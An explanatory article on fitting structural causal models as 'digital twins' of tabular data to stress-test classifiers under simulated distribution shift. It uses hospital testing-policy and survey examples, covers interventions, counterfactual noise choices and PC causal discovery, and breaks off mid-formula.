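# Structural causal models as digital twins for stress-testing machine-learning systems

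## What are a structural causal model, a digital twin and a stress test?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that describes how data are generated. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and a random term. Economists and statisticians have long used SCMs to predict the effects of changing one part of a system. Some machine-learning researchers now use them to test trained models. They fit an SCM to a model's training data, alter an equation, generate new data from the altered SCM, and check whether the trained model still works on the new data. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, call their fitted SCM a "digital twin", a term from engineering.

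### Good scores and changed worlds

Most of the trained models at issue are classifiers: programs that learn from labelled examples (patients with and without a disease, say) to label new cases. Their developers usually set a random part of the data aside, train on the rest, and score the classifier on the part it has never seen. A good score on these held-out data rules out that the classifier has merely memorised its examples. It does not establish much more. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the score as a contract about average performance on future data, on the condition that those data come from the same distribution as the training data. (A distribution, here, is just how often each combination of values turns up.)

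In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses complained that there were too many. This widely used program warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

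However, this case is weaker evidence than it seems that a good model deteriorated. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were right, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, so even an excellent model might have raised more alerts. This model may also never have been very good. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, cites an outside evaluation in which it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a clearer drop in performance. Norgeot and colleagues trained a model on a university hospital's records to predict the course of rheumatoid arthritis. It scored 0.91 there and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 means a ranking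 no better than chance.

A *distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the label. The joint distribution splits into two factors,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X),$$

and either can move. If only $P(X)$ moves, the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, give the example of a program that learns to recognise cars from pictures of sunny days and then meets rain and snow. A car is still a car.

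*Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$: the same input now calls for a different answer. Hospitals test for heart attacks by measuring troponin, a protein, in the blood. Older versions of the test came back positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, while newer and more sensitive ones come back positive in a variety of conditions. A classifier that learned from the old test will read too much into a positive result from the new one. (The share of positive results changes as well, so this is a shift in both factors. Real cases are often like that.)

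Barboza and colleagues apply "concept drift" to both kinds of change, whereas *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of programs that track what students have learned, uses it only for changes in $P(Y \mid X)$. The narrower sense is more useful here because it refers to the shift that study calls perhaps the hardest to adapt to, given that classifiers estimate $P(Y \mid X)$. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) explains that tabular data are especially prone to this shift because they leave out variables that matter. With images, people keep labelling consistently, and the shift tends to be in the inputs.

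### Variables, noise and equations

A hospital table might record each patient's age, whether the patient has a certain disease, and whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. (This example is simplified from one in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* by Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022).) Age affects the chance of disease. Age and disease both affect whether the doctor orders the test, since doctors respond to symptoms and worry more about older patients. A *causal graph* is a diagram that has an arrow from each direct cause, or *parent*, to its effect and contains no loops. Here the arrows go from age to disease, from age to test and from disease to test.

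The SCM adds equations to the arrows. With $A$ for age, $Y$ for disease and $O$ for an ordered test, one version is

$$A := U_A, \qquad Y := \mathbf{1}[\,U_Y < p(A)\,], \qquad O := \mathbf{1}[\,U_O < q(A,Y)\,].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. So $p(A)$ is the chance of disease at a given age, and $q(A,Y)$ is the chance that a doctor orders the test for a patient of that age and state of health. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left and never the reverse.

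That is a complete SCM, with three variables ($A$, $Y$, $O$), one noise term ($U_A$, $U_Y$, $U_O$) and one equation for each variable, and a distribution for the noise. $U_A$ follows the ages of the hospital's patients, and the other two are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise terms stand for everything the table omits, such as a patient's genes or a doctor's mood. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) requires them to be independent of one another. The reason, given in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), is that dependent noise terms would share a cause, and that cause would belong in the graph.

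A single equation with its noise term is a *mechanism*. One can equally describe it as a conditional distribution, the distribution of a variable given its parents, and the joint distribution is then the product of the mechanisms:

$$P(A,Y,O) = P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P(O \mid A,Y).$$

### Changing one mechanism and leaving the rest

The whole method depends on the assumption that a hospital can change $q$ without changing $p$. This is a claim about the world and doesn't follow from the algebra. The economist Trygve Haavelmo already assumed something similar in the 1940s. Schölkopf and colleagues call it the principle of independent causal mechanisms and illustrate it with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the expected temperature at a given altitude is about the same in both countries. If the same data are instead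 described as a distribution of temperatures and a distribution of altitudes at each temperature, both parts differ between the countries.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) splits the principle into two, rightly, because one can hold without the other. The first, which is the only one a simulator needs, is that intervening on one mechanism doesn't affect the others. The second is that data about one mechanism carry no information about the others.

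It also needs the right graph, or at least the right parents for whatever it changes. Thams and colleagues point out that the hospital's distribution can also be factored into the chance of disease, the chance of a test given disease, and the distribution of everything else given those two. This factorization is valid, but changing the second factor while holding the other two fixed can change the simulated patients' ages, as if the hospital's testing policy affected how old its patients are.

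It is unclear how far real changes respect the principle. Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. The pandemic was a large change that, within weeks, altered who came to hospital, how ill they were and what a fever indicated. A tester can imitate such an event by altering several equations at once, but has to know which ones to alter.

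### What a changed mechanism does to a classifier

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and doctors order the test for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. A crude classifier flags every patient whose doctor ordered the test. Its *precision* is the share of flagged patients who are sick, its *recall* is the share of sick patients it flags, and its *accuracy* is the share of all patients it labels correctly. Then the hospital changes its policy and tests half of the healthy patients.

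| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with a test (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy patients with a test (of 900) | 90 | 450 |
| Precision | 47% | 15% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 53% |

The disease is as common as before and affects the same people, but a patient with a test order now has a 15% chance of having it, down from 47%. The change in the doctors' mechanism has therefore caused concept drift for the classifier, even though the mechanism behind the disease is the same. Anyone who monitored only recall would have missed this. Accuracy can also mislead when one label is rare. A classifier that flagged nobody would find no sick patients, yet it would be 90% accurate here, one point better than the crude rule under the old policy.

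Barboza and colleagues produce concept drift more directly, by altering the label's own equation in SCMs that generate artificial data streams. They shift the inputs alone by altering the variables that have no parents. Classifiers' accuracy tended to fall after the shifts in $P(Y \mid X)$ and then recover gradually. Those SCMs are invented rather than fitted to any real process, so a hospital can't use the result to judge its own classifier, but it does confirm that altering the label's equation can lower accuracy.

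### Stress tests, and two poor substitutes

A *stress test* evaluates a system on inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. D'Amour and colleagues include in this category comparisons between groups, such as people with different skin types, and tests that modify a single case to see whether the answer changes when it should not. An SCM supplies a different kind of stress test, a new test set from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a specified way. Software engineers have tested their systems under stress for decades. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) complain that machine-learning testers have mostly measured the likelihood of error on a reference dataset.

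Held-out data cannot serve as a stress test, because a random slice of the old data has the same distribution as the rest. They also cannot separate good models from bad ones when the models' held-out scores are alike. D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random parts of training). The copies had equivalent held-out scores, but their performance on stress tests varied in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Data from another hospital would be better, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls such external validation the minimum for clinical credibility. But nobody can collect data on a testing policy that no hospital has adopted yet.

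The other cheap option is random noise. A tester shuffles a column, or adds random amounts to it, and watches the score fall. The trouble is that columns depend on one another. A shuffled table may contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, as *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes. Give the hospital's table a fourth column for the test result, shuffle the column for ordered tests, and some patients will have results from tests that nobody ordered. A classifier that stumbles over such records may be fragile, or the records may simply be absurd, and Lafrance and colleagues object that the score cannot separate the two. (For security testing absurd records are fair game, since an attacker might submit them on purpose.)

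Gentler noise causes a milder form of the same problem. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) perturbs two features that have a correlation of 0.95, first with noise that treats them as independent and then with noise that keeps their correlation. Both features have a variance of 1, so the independent noise typically changes the difference between them about four and a half times as much as the correlated noise does, which produces combinations that are very rare in real data. As the paper warns, though, an improbable combination is not necessarily impossible.

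Keeping every correlation does not make shuffling suitable for stress tests either. *Trustworthy Feature Importance* proposes restricted shuffles that, under an assumption about the features, provably follow the original distribution. This works for measuring how much each feature matters, but a stress test would then use data with the same distribution as the held-out data. The tester needs to change one dependence deliberately and keep the others.

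### The proposal

In engineering, a *digital twin* is a virtual counterpart of a real system. People keep it up to date with data from that system and use it to make predictions and decisions. This is roughly the definition in the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). Lafrance and colleagues use the term in what they call a "specific, limited sense", to mean a simulation that has known limitations and isn't presented as a perfect replica.

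Under this proposal, the hospital would first fit the SCM to its records, so that the model generates artificial patients who resemble the real ones. In the model, it would then raise the chance that doctors test healthy patients, leave the equations for age and disease unchanged, and generate a new set of patients. Each patient comes with a correct label, because the simulator generates the disease along with everything else. The hospital would then run the classifier on these patients without retraining it, and compute its precision and recall. It could do all of this before changing its policy or putting the classifier to use.

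## How does a structural causal model simulate a change that has not happened?

An example small enough to check by hand shows how such a simulation works. In the simplest simulation that Thams and colleagues describe, half of the patients have a disease ($Y = 1$), and doctors order a laboratory test ($O = 1$) more often for the sick than for the healthy. The original also includes the test's result. Without it, the equations are

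$$Y := \mathbf{1}[\,U_Y < 0.5\,], \qquad O := \mathbf{1}[\,U_O < \sigma(-1 + 2Y)\,],$$

with both noise terms uniform between 0 and 1. The quantity $-1 + 2Y$ is the *log-odds* of a test, which is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ when the chance of a test is $p$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Healthy patients have log-odds of $-1$, or a 26.9% chance of a test. Sick patients have log-odds of 1, or a 73.1% chance.

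The classifier is again the crude one that flags every patient whose doctor ordered the test. Its accuracy, precision and recall are all 73.1%. (They coincide only because half of the patients are sick and the two testing rates happen to add up to 100%.)

### Sampling in causal order

*Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017), a standard textbook, describes how to generate data from an SCM. The procedure draws a value for every noise term, computes the roots (the variables without parents), and then computes each remaining variable once all its parents have values.

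Disease is the only root here. Suppose the draws for one artificial patient are $U_Y = 0.31$ and $U_O = 0.80$. The patient is sick because 0.31 is below 0.5. A sick patient gets a test only if $U_O$ is below 0.731, so this patient goes untested and the classifier misses the disease.

Drawing new noise values generates another patient. Thams and colleagues drew 10,000 patients for each testing policy to plot how a similar classifier's performance depends on the policy. With that many patients, the simulated accuracy in the present example would typically be within about half a percentage point of the exact figure. Generating more patients reduces this error but does not correct errors in the equations.

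The procedure requires a graph with no loops. Otherwise there may be no variable to start from, and the equations may have no solution. One exercise in the textbook has the equations $X := Y + N_X$ and $Y := X + N_Y$. Adding them shows that a solution exists only if the two noise terms cancel exactly, which independent continuous noise terms practically never do.

### Setting a variable from outside

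The simplest change is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a value from outside. Under $do(O = 1)$, the tester deletes the equation for $O$, writes $O := 1$ in its place, and leaves the other equations alone. In terms of probabilities, this removes one factor from the product of mechanisms. If the variables are $V_1, \dots, V_d$ and $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$, then

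$$P(v_1, \dots, v_d \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{i\,:\,V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

for every combination of values in which $X$ equals $x$, and zero for all others. Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of the book *Causality*, calls this a truncated factorization.

In the example, only $P(Y)$ is left. Half of the patients are sick and every patient has a test order, so the classifier flags everyone. Its accuracy and precision are 50%, and its recall is 100%.

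In the old data, 73.1% of the tested patients are sick because doctors chose whom to test, so it would be a mistake to use those records in place of the simulation. Pearl illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Somebody who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry, but turning it on gives no information about the season. Similarly, a test order is evidence of disease only while doctors order tests in response to disease.

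An intervention also changes a variable's effects but not its causes. Under $do(Y = 1)$ everyone is sick and the testing rate rises from 50% to 73.1%, whereas testing everyone, $do(O = 1)$, doesn't make anyone sick. Peters and colleagues give the example that whitening people's teeth has no effect on whether they smoke.

The calculation changes only the equation that the tester replaces. If a government fixes the price of a product, an economist can replace the producers' equation with the fixed price and keep the equation for consumers' demand. But consumers may start hoarding because they expect shortages. Pearl notes that the economist then has to add this reaction to the model.

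### Changing how a variable responds

A hospital is more likely to loosen its criteria for a test than to test everybody. For this the tester needs a *mechanism change*, which alters how a variable responds to its parents without cutting it off from them. One factor of the product gets a new version, and the rest stay as they were:

$$P_\delta(v_1, \dots, v_d) = P_\delta(o \mid pa_O) \prod_{i\,:\,V_i \neq O} P(v_i \mid pa_i).$$

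The number $\delta$ is the size of the change, and $\delta = 0$ gives back the original distribution. For a variable with two values, Thams and colleagues add a *shift function* $s$ to the log-odds:

$$P_\delta(O = 1 \mid pa_O) = \sigma\big(\eta(pa_O) + s(pa_O; \delta)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the original log-odds, which can depend on the parents in any way. The shift can be the same for everyone or differ between sick and healthy patients. Lafrance and colleagues instead scale a coefficient $\beta$ in the equation, so that $\beta' = (1 + \delta)\beta$. With $\delta = -0.35$, for instance, the 2 in the doctors' equation becomes 1.3, and their decisions depend less on whether the patient is sick.

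| Change to the doctors' equation | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Add 1 to everyone's log-odds | 50.0% | 88.1% | 69.0% | 63.8% | 88.1% |
| Subtract 1 from everyone's log-odds | 11.9% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| Add 1 for healthy patients only | 50.0% | 73.1% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 73.1% |
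| Weaken the response to disease by 35% | 26.9% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 68.1% | 57.4% |
| $do(O = 1)$ | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

When doctors become more willing to test everyone, the classifier finds more of the sick but raises many more false alarms. When they become more reluctant, it raises far fewer false alarms but misses half of the sick. Accuracy is exactly the same in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy couldn't tell them apart.

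The symmetry is specific to this classifier. The classifier in the original simulation also uses the test's result, and Thams and colleagues found that its predictions improved slightly when testing became a little more common, because more patients then had a result. The predictions got worse when testing increased a lot, and a decrease did more harm than an increase of the same size. The size of a shift therefore doesn't determine how much harm it does, so the tester has to run the actual classifier on the simulated patients.

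Adding to the log-odds of a test works better than adding to the probability itself, because ten percentage points is a modest change to a 60% chance but multiplies a chance of 1 in 10,000 by about a thousand. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the 60% chance to 80% and the smaller one to less than 3 in 10,000. A tester can still specify the change as an overall testing rate. Thams and colleagues prove that, for a shift that is the same for everyone, each achievable overall rate corresponds to exactly one value of $\delta$. Here, adding 1 raises the share of all patients who get a test from 50% to 69%.

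A shift function can also introduce a dependence that did not exist before. Suppose doctors used to ignore age and a new guideline tells them to test older patients more. Multiplying a coefficient cannot represent this, because the coefficient for age is zero and stays zero. Adding an age-dependent term to the log-odds can, provided that the new arrow creates no loop. (Testers can also search for the most damaging $\delta$ within some limit, instead of picking one.)

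### Why the joint distribution is not enough

In the original hospital, 36.6% of patients are sick and tested, 13.4% are sick and untested, 13.4% are healthy and tested, and 36.6% are healthy and untested. A generator that reproduces these four figures produces patients whom nobody could distinguish from the real ones. It still provides no way of working out what a new policy would do, as a second SCM makes clear:

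$$O := \mathbf{1}[\,U_O < 0.5\,], \qquad Y := \mathbf{1}[\,U_Y < \sigma(-1 + 2O)\,].$$

The arrow now goes from test to disease, and all four figures are the same as before. The two models' predictions differ once the tester changes something. Under $do(O = 1)$ the reversed model gives an accuracy of 73.1% instead of 50%. If the tester raises the testing rate to 69%, the accuracy stays at 73.1% while the share of sick patients rises from 50% to 58.8%, because the reversed model treats testing as a cause of disease.

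More records of the same two variables would not help, because both models would fit them perfectly. We can rule out the second model because we know that doctors' orders do not cause the disease. More generally, Peters and colleagues prove that every joint distribution of two real-valued variables has an SCM in each direction, and Pearl notes that even a complete joint distribution doesn't determine the effects of interventions.

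The same problem affects the neural networks commonly used to generate artificial tables, such as generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. These learn to imitate the joint distribution. Lafrance and colleagues object that the networks' internal variables are too entangled to alter one mechanism at a time. If a tester tried to get around this by having such a network generate more patients with a test order, 73.1% of those patients would be sick, as in the old data, so the tester would in effect be simulating the reversed model.

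The joint distribution is still useful. If disease is the only parent of the test order, and the two have no unrecorded common cause, the tester can use the four figures to calculate the shares of sick and healthy patients who get a test, then change those shares without changing the prevalence of disease. This also requires the causal graph, which a more faithful imitation of the data would not supply.

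### Asking about one patient

Take a real patient who was sick and went untested. Would this patient have had a test if the hospital had already added 1 to everyone's log-odds? This is a *counterfactual*, a question about what would have happened to one particular case. Pearl answers such questions in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction: infer the noise from what happened, change the model, and recompute the outcome with the inferred noise. If $e$ stands for the evidence about the case and $O_\delta(u)$ for the value that the changed model gives $O$ when the noise is $u$, then

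$$P(O_\delta = 1 \mid e) = \sum_u P(u \mid e)\,\mathbf{1}[\,O_\delta(u) = 1\,],$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the noise is continuous.

The patient was sick and had no test, so $U_O$ must lie between 0.731 and 1, and every value in that range is equally likely. Under the new policy, a sick patient gets a test if $U_O$ is below 0.881. The answer is therefore

$$\frac{0.881 - 0.731}{1 - 0.731} \approx 55.7\%.$$

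(Some authors instead add logistic noise to the log-odds and order a test when the total is positive. This is the same model in different units, so it gives the same answer.) We don't need to infer $U_O$ for the artificial patient from earlier, because the simulator drew it as 0.80. That is below 0.881, so the patient gets a test under the new policy.

Now suppose that whether a patient gets a test depends on a separate, independent noise term under each policy, $U_{\text{old}}$ under the old one and $U_{\text{new}}$ under the new one, with the same thresholds as before. The fact that the patient went untested under the old policy then gives no information about $U_{\text{new}}$, so the chance of a test under the new policy is 88.1%, the same as for any other sick patient.

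The two models sort 1,000 sick patients differently:

| Sick patients who would get a test | One noise term | Separate noise terms |
|---|---|---|
| Under both policies | 731 | 644 |
| Only under the new policy | 150 | 237 |
| Only under the old policy | 0 | 87 |
| Under neither | 119 | 32 |

Summing the rows gives both models 731 tests under the old policy and 881 under the new. Their totals for healthy patients also match, so the models give the same accuracy, precision and recall throughout the earlier table. Even a perfect randomised trial that assigned each patient to one of the two policies could not distinguish the models, because it would observe each patient under only one policy. The totals are compatible with any answer from 55.7% to 100% for the untested patient. The model with a single noise term gives the lowest answer because it assumes that everyone tested under the old policy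 would also be tested under the looser one.

Pearl gives a starker example, a trial in which half of the patients die whether or not they receive the treatment. This result fits a treatment that does nothing, but it also fits one that kills everyone who would otherwise have lived and saves everyone who would otherwise have died. The chance that a patient who died under treatment would have survived without it is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs models that agree on every $do$ intervention, and proves that the extra information needed to determine their counterfactuals can grow in proportion to the number of variables.

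### Choosing the noise

Claims about individuals require choosing between such models on grounds other than fit. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) examine this choice for outcomes with several categories. A simple model divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each category, and selects the category whose segment contains a uniform noise term. Rearranging the segments changes no probability, but it can change the counterfactuals, sometimes absurdly. In their example, a different action makes one outcome less likely and leaves the probability of the observed outcome unchanged, yet the model implies that the case would have switched to the outcome that became less likely. They propose a noise distribution, the Gumbel-max mechanism, that rules out such reversals. With only two categories, it reduces to the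 single logistic noise term and therefore gives the same 55.7%.

People often make the choice for numerical variables without noticing. Many models compute a variable as a function of its parents plus noise. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out that this form already determines the counterfactuals, because each case keeps its rank. A patient whose blood pressure is higher than that of 90% of comparable patients would still be above 90% of them after the change. An analyst who finds this implausible can't correct it by adjusting a coefficient, because that would also change the population figures.

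In the hospital example, whether to use one noise term or separate ones depends on what the noise represents. If some sick patients go untested because their symptoms are mild, they would probably be borderline under the new policy too, so a single noise term is reasonable. If they go untested because the doctor was in a hurry that day, separate noise terms may be closer to the truth. Pearl interprets counterfactuals as claims about what persists over time, so a hospital could sometimes get evidence from patients who came in with the same complaint under both policies, if it is willing to assume that whatever kept them from a test the first time was still there the second. Peters and colleagues mention another possibility, in which the noise is a rare medical condition that a slow test reveals only after the doctor has had to choose a treatment.

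A stress test usually doesn't need any of this. To compute the classifier's precision under a new policy, the tester needs the right graph, the conditional distribution of each variable given its parents, and a correct description of the change. Any noise terms that reproduce those distributions will work. For example, Lafrance and colleagues score their classifiers on whole simulated datasets, so their results don't depend on which of these noise models is true.

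Inferring the noise can still be useful for population figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method by Buesing and colleagues that infers the noise behind recorded episodes, swaps in a new decision policy and recomputes what would have happened. If the SCM is correct, the average over all cases matches that of an ordinary simulation of the new policy. In the hospital example, the 731 tested sick patients keep their tests and 55.7% of the other 269 gain one, which again makes 881. In an experiment in a small artificial grid world, the method's error kept falling as the recorded data grew, while the error of a purely simulated estimate stayed at the level set by its model's bias.

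Unsafe questions can be about groups as well as individuals. "How many sick patients will the classifier flag under the new policy?" has the same answer in both models, 881 in 1,000. But "How many of the sick patients whom it misses today would it flag?" has the answer 150 in one model and 237 in the other, because the question selects patients by what happened to them under the old policy. The number of sick patients whose prediction would change also depends on the model. It is 150 with a single noise term and 324 with separate ones. A simulator that reuses each patient's noise will output such numbers without warning that they depend on an assumption about the noise that cannot be checked against the population data.

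## How is the simulator built from data?

The graph and equations were given in the hospital example, but a tester usually starts with only a table of records and some knowledge of where it came from. Lafrance and colleagues turn such a table into a simulator in three phases. They infer a causal graph from the data, fit an equation for each variable given its parents, and check that the fitted SCM generates data resembling the original table. The result is an *SCM twin*, an SCM fitted to one data-generating process and used to simulate it.

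Lafrance and colleagues' main twin imitates the Mental Health in Tech survey, which Open Sourcing Mental Illness conducts among technology workers. It has 23 variables: the respondent's age and 22 multiple-choice answers about personal background, the employer's policies and attitudes to mental health. The classifiers under test predict one of these answers, whether the respondent has ever sought treatment for a mental-health condition. Lafrance and colleagues also built a twin of LUCAS, a toy dataset about lung cancer that comes with its true causal graph.

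### Finding the arrows

They find the graph with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It tests whether two variables are statistically independent, either in the whole table or among cases that share the same values of other variables.

Four of the LUCAS variables show how it works. In the true graph, anxiety and peer pressure both cause smoking, and smoking causes yellow fingers. (The percentages below follow from the probabilities in *LUCAS and LUCAP*, the dataset's documentation, which warns that they are completely made up.) PC proceeds as follows:

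1. Connect every pair of variables, which gives six lines.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. Here these are anxiety and peer pressure, since 64% of people are anxious with or without peer pressure.
3. Delete the line between any two variables that become independent once a third is fixed. Anxious people have yellow fingers more often than calm people, 87% against 62%. But among smokers the share is 95% in both groups, and among non-smokers it is 23% in both, so this line goes. The line between peer pressure and yellow fingers goes for the same reason.
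4. Turn the remaining lines into arrows where the tests allow it.

The three remaining lines all connect to smoking. Anxiety and peer pressure are independent in the whole population, but among smokers, 78% of people without peer pressure are anxious, compared with 69% of those with it. Someone who smokes without peer pressure is more likely to have another reason. This pattern requires both anxiety and peer pressure to have arrows pointing into smoking. If smoking caused either of them, the two would be associated in the whole population and independent among smokers.

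The last arrow must then run from smoking to yellow fingers. If it ran the other way, smoking would be a common effect of anxiety and yellow fingers, and those two would be independent in the population, which they are not. With more variables, PC repeats the third step while fixing two variables at a time, then three, and so on. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) goes through the same steps on an abstract graph of this shape.

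### Arrows that the tests leave open

LUCAS also has an arrow from genetics to attention disorder. Reversing it changes none of the independences among the twelve variables, so more data would not help determine its direction, as with the reversed hospital model. PC leaves such a line without an arrowhead, so its output represents a class of graphs that imply the same independences. A graph with this mix of lines and arrows is called a *completed partially directed acyclic graph*, or CPDAG.

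A simulator can't run until every arrow in its causal graph has a direction. Lafrance and colleagues supply the missing directions by adding constraints from outside the data. In the survey, they required age, gender, self-employment and family history of mental illness to have no causes in the graph, and treatment to have no effects in it. With these constraints, every arrow had a direction.

A survey answer clearly can't cause someone's age, but the constraint on treatment is more doubtful. The twin treats whether respondents know which mental-health care options their employer provides as a direct cause of treatment. But people may well learn about their options because they are seeking treatment. The survey asked all its questions at once, so the data don't show which came first. Lafrance and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with another question, on whether a condition interferes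 with the respondent's work, though they argue that its wording supports the causal direction they chose.

### What has to be true for this to work

As the table grows, PC converges to the right class of graphs if several assumptions hold. One is that there are no *unmeasured confounders*, meaning unrecorded common causes of two recorded variables. The survey probably violates this assumption because none of the 23 variables records whether the respondent has a mental-health condition, which presumably affects both the answer about interference with work and the decision to seek treatment. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for unmeasured confounders but determines the direction of fewer arrows.

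The *causal Markov condition* requires each variable to be independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects, once its parents are fixed. *Faithfulness*, roughly the converse, requires the data to contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Suppose older patients are sicker, which leads to more tests, but doctors order fewer tests for older patients than for equally sick younger ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. Age and testing would then look unrelated, and PC would wrongly delete the arrow between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation can produce the same mistake in a table of ordinary size.

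The graph must also have no loops. The survey's graph would have one if interference with work led people to seek treatment and treatment then reduced the interference. Lafrance and colleagues add a fifth assumption, that the equations they fit afterwards are linear.

Even if all of this holds, the guarantee applies only with unlimited data. PC keeps a line only if every test finds the two variables dependent at a chosen significance level, which Lafrance and colleagues set at 0.05. In a small table, a weak but real effect can easily fail one test, and PC then deletes its line. Glymour and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally provide neither error probabilities for finite samples nor confidence intervals for the graph. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning*, a review of methods for biomedicine, adds that the original algorithm's result can depend on the order of the columns.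 A variant called PC-stable fixes this by waiting until the end of each round to delete lines.

*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a more cautious version of PC limits the rate of false causal claims in finite samples, under a much weaker form of faithfulness. The proof assumes linear relationships with normally distributed noise, so it does not apply to a table of multiple-choice answers.

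### Fitting an equation to each variable

Once the graph is complete, each variable gets an equation whose form depends on the variable's type. For a numerical variable with parents, Lafrance and colleagues use a weighted sum of the parents plus normally distributed noise. Neither of their twins uses this form, because LUCAS contains only yes-or-no variables and the survey's only numerical variable, age, has no parents.

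For a variable with two categories they fit a logistic regression, which gives the log-odds of the second category. They then add normal noise $U$ and select the second category if the resulting probability exceeds one half. That is the same as

$$V := \mathbf{1}[\,b + \beta_1\,pa_1 + \dots + \beta_m\,pa_m + U > 0\,],$$

where $pa_1, \dots, pa_m$ are the values of the parents, the $\beta$s are their coefficients and $b$ is the intercept. Without the noise, everyone with the same values of the parents would get the same answer.

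The size of the noise also affects the strength of the simulated relationship. At log-odds of 1, a logistic regression gives the second category a probability of 73.1%. If $U$ has a standard deviation of 1, the equation selects that category 84.1% of the time, so the simulated relationship is stronger than the fitted one. With a standard deviation of about 1.6, the equation selects it 73.1% of the time. Logistic noise would match the regression exactly at every value of the log-odds.

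For a variable with more than two categories, the regression has one weighted sum per category. The simulator adds separate noise to each sum and selects the category with the largest total. With three categories and two parents, the whole mechanism apart from its noise comes down to nine numbers:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \beta_{0,0} & \beta_{0,1} & b_0 \\ \beta_{1,0} & \beta_{1,1} & b_1 \\ \beta_{2,0} & \beta_{2,1} & b_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

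Each row of the matrix corresponds to a category, and each of the first two columns to a parent. A tester can weaken one parent's influence by shrinking the values in its column, or make a category more common for everybody by raising its intercept. Variables without parents have no such matrix. The simulator draws categorical ones from the observed frequencies, which the tester can edit directly. It draws numerical ones from a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted combination of bell curves, whose means, variances and weights the tester can also change. A *white-box simulator* is one whose parameters a person can read and change one at a time.

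Simple equations are easier to read but can miss real patterns. Lafrance and colleagues encode answers as numbers and give each parent variable a single coefficient in each sum. The possible answers about interference with work are "Never", "Rarely", "Sometimes", "Often" and, for people who left the question blank, "No answer". With one coefficient, each step along the numerical code shifts the log-odds by the same amount, including steps to or from "No answer", wherever it falls in the code.

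LUCAS shows a different limitation. In its probability table, peer pressure raises the log-odds of smoking by 1.35 for calm people but only by 0.50 for anxious people. A logistic regression that adds the separate effects of anxiety and peer pressure has to give both groups the same increase. Its best estimate is that 70% of calm people under peer pressure smoke, when the true figure is 75%. An extra term for the combination of anxiety and peer pressure would remove the error but would add one more coefficient to interpret.

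### Deciding whether to accept the twin

Before they change anything, Lafrance and colleagues compare the twin with the real data in three ways. They begin with the covariances, which measure how each pair of variables varies together. Let $S$ be the matrix of covariances in the real table and $\Sigma$ the matrix that the twin implies, with $N$ rows and $p$ variables. The mismatch is

$$\chi^2 = (N-1)\left[\ln|\Sigma| - \ln|S| + \mathrm{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) - p\right],$$

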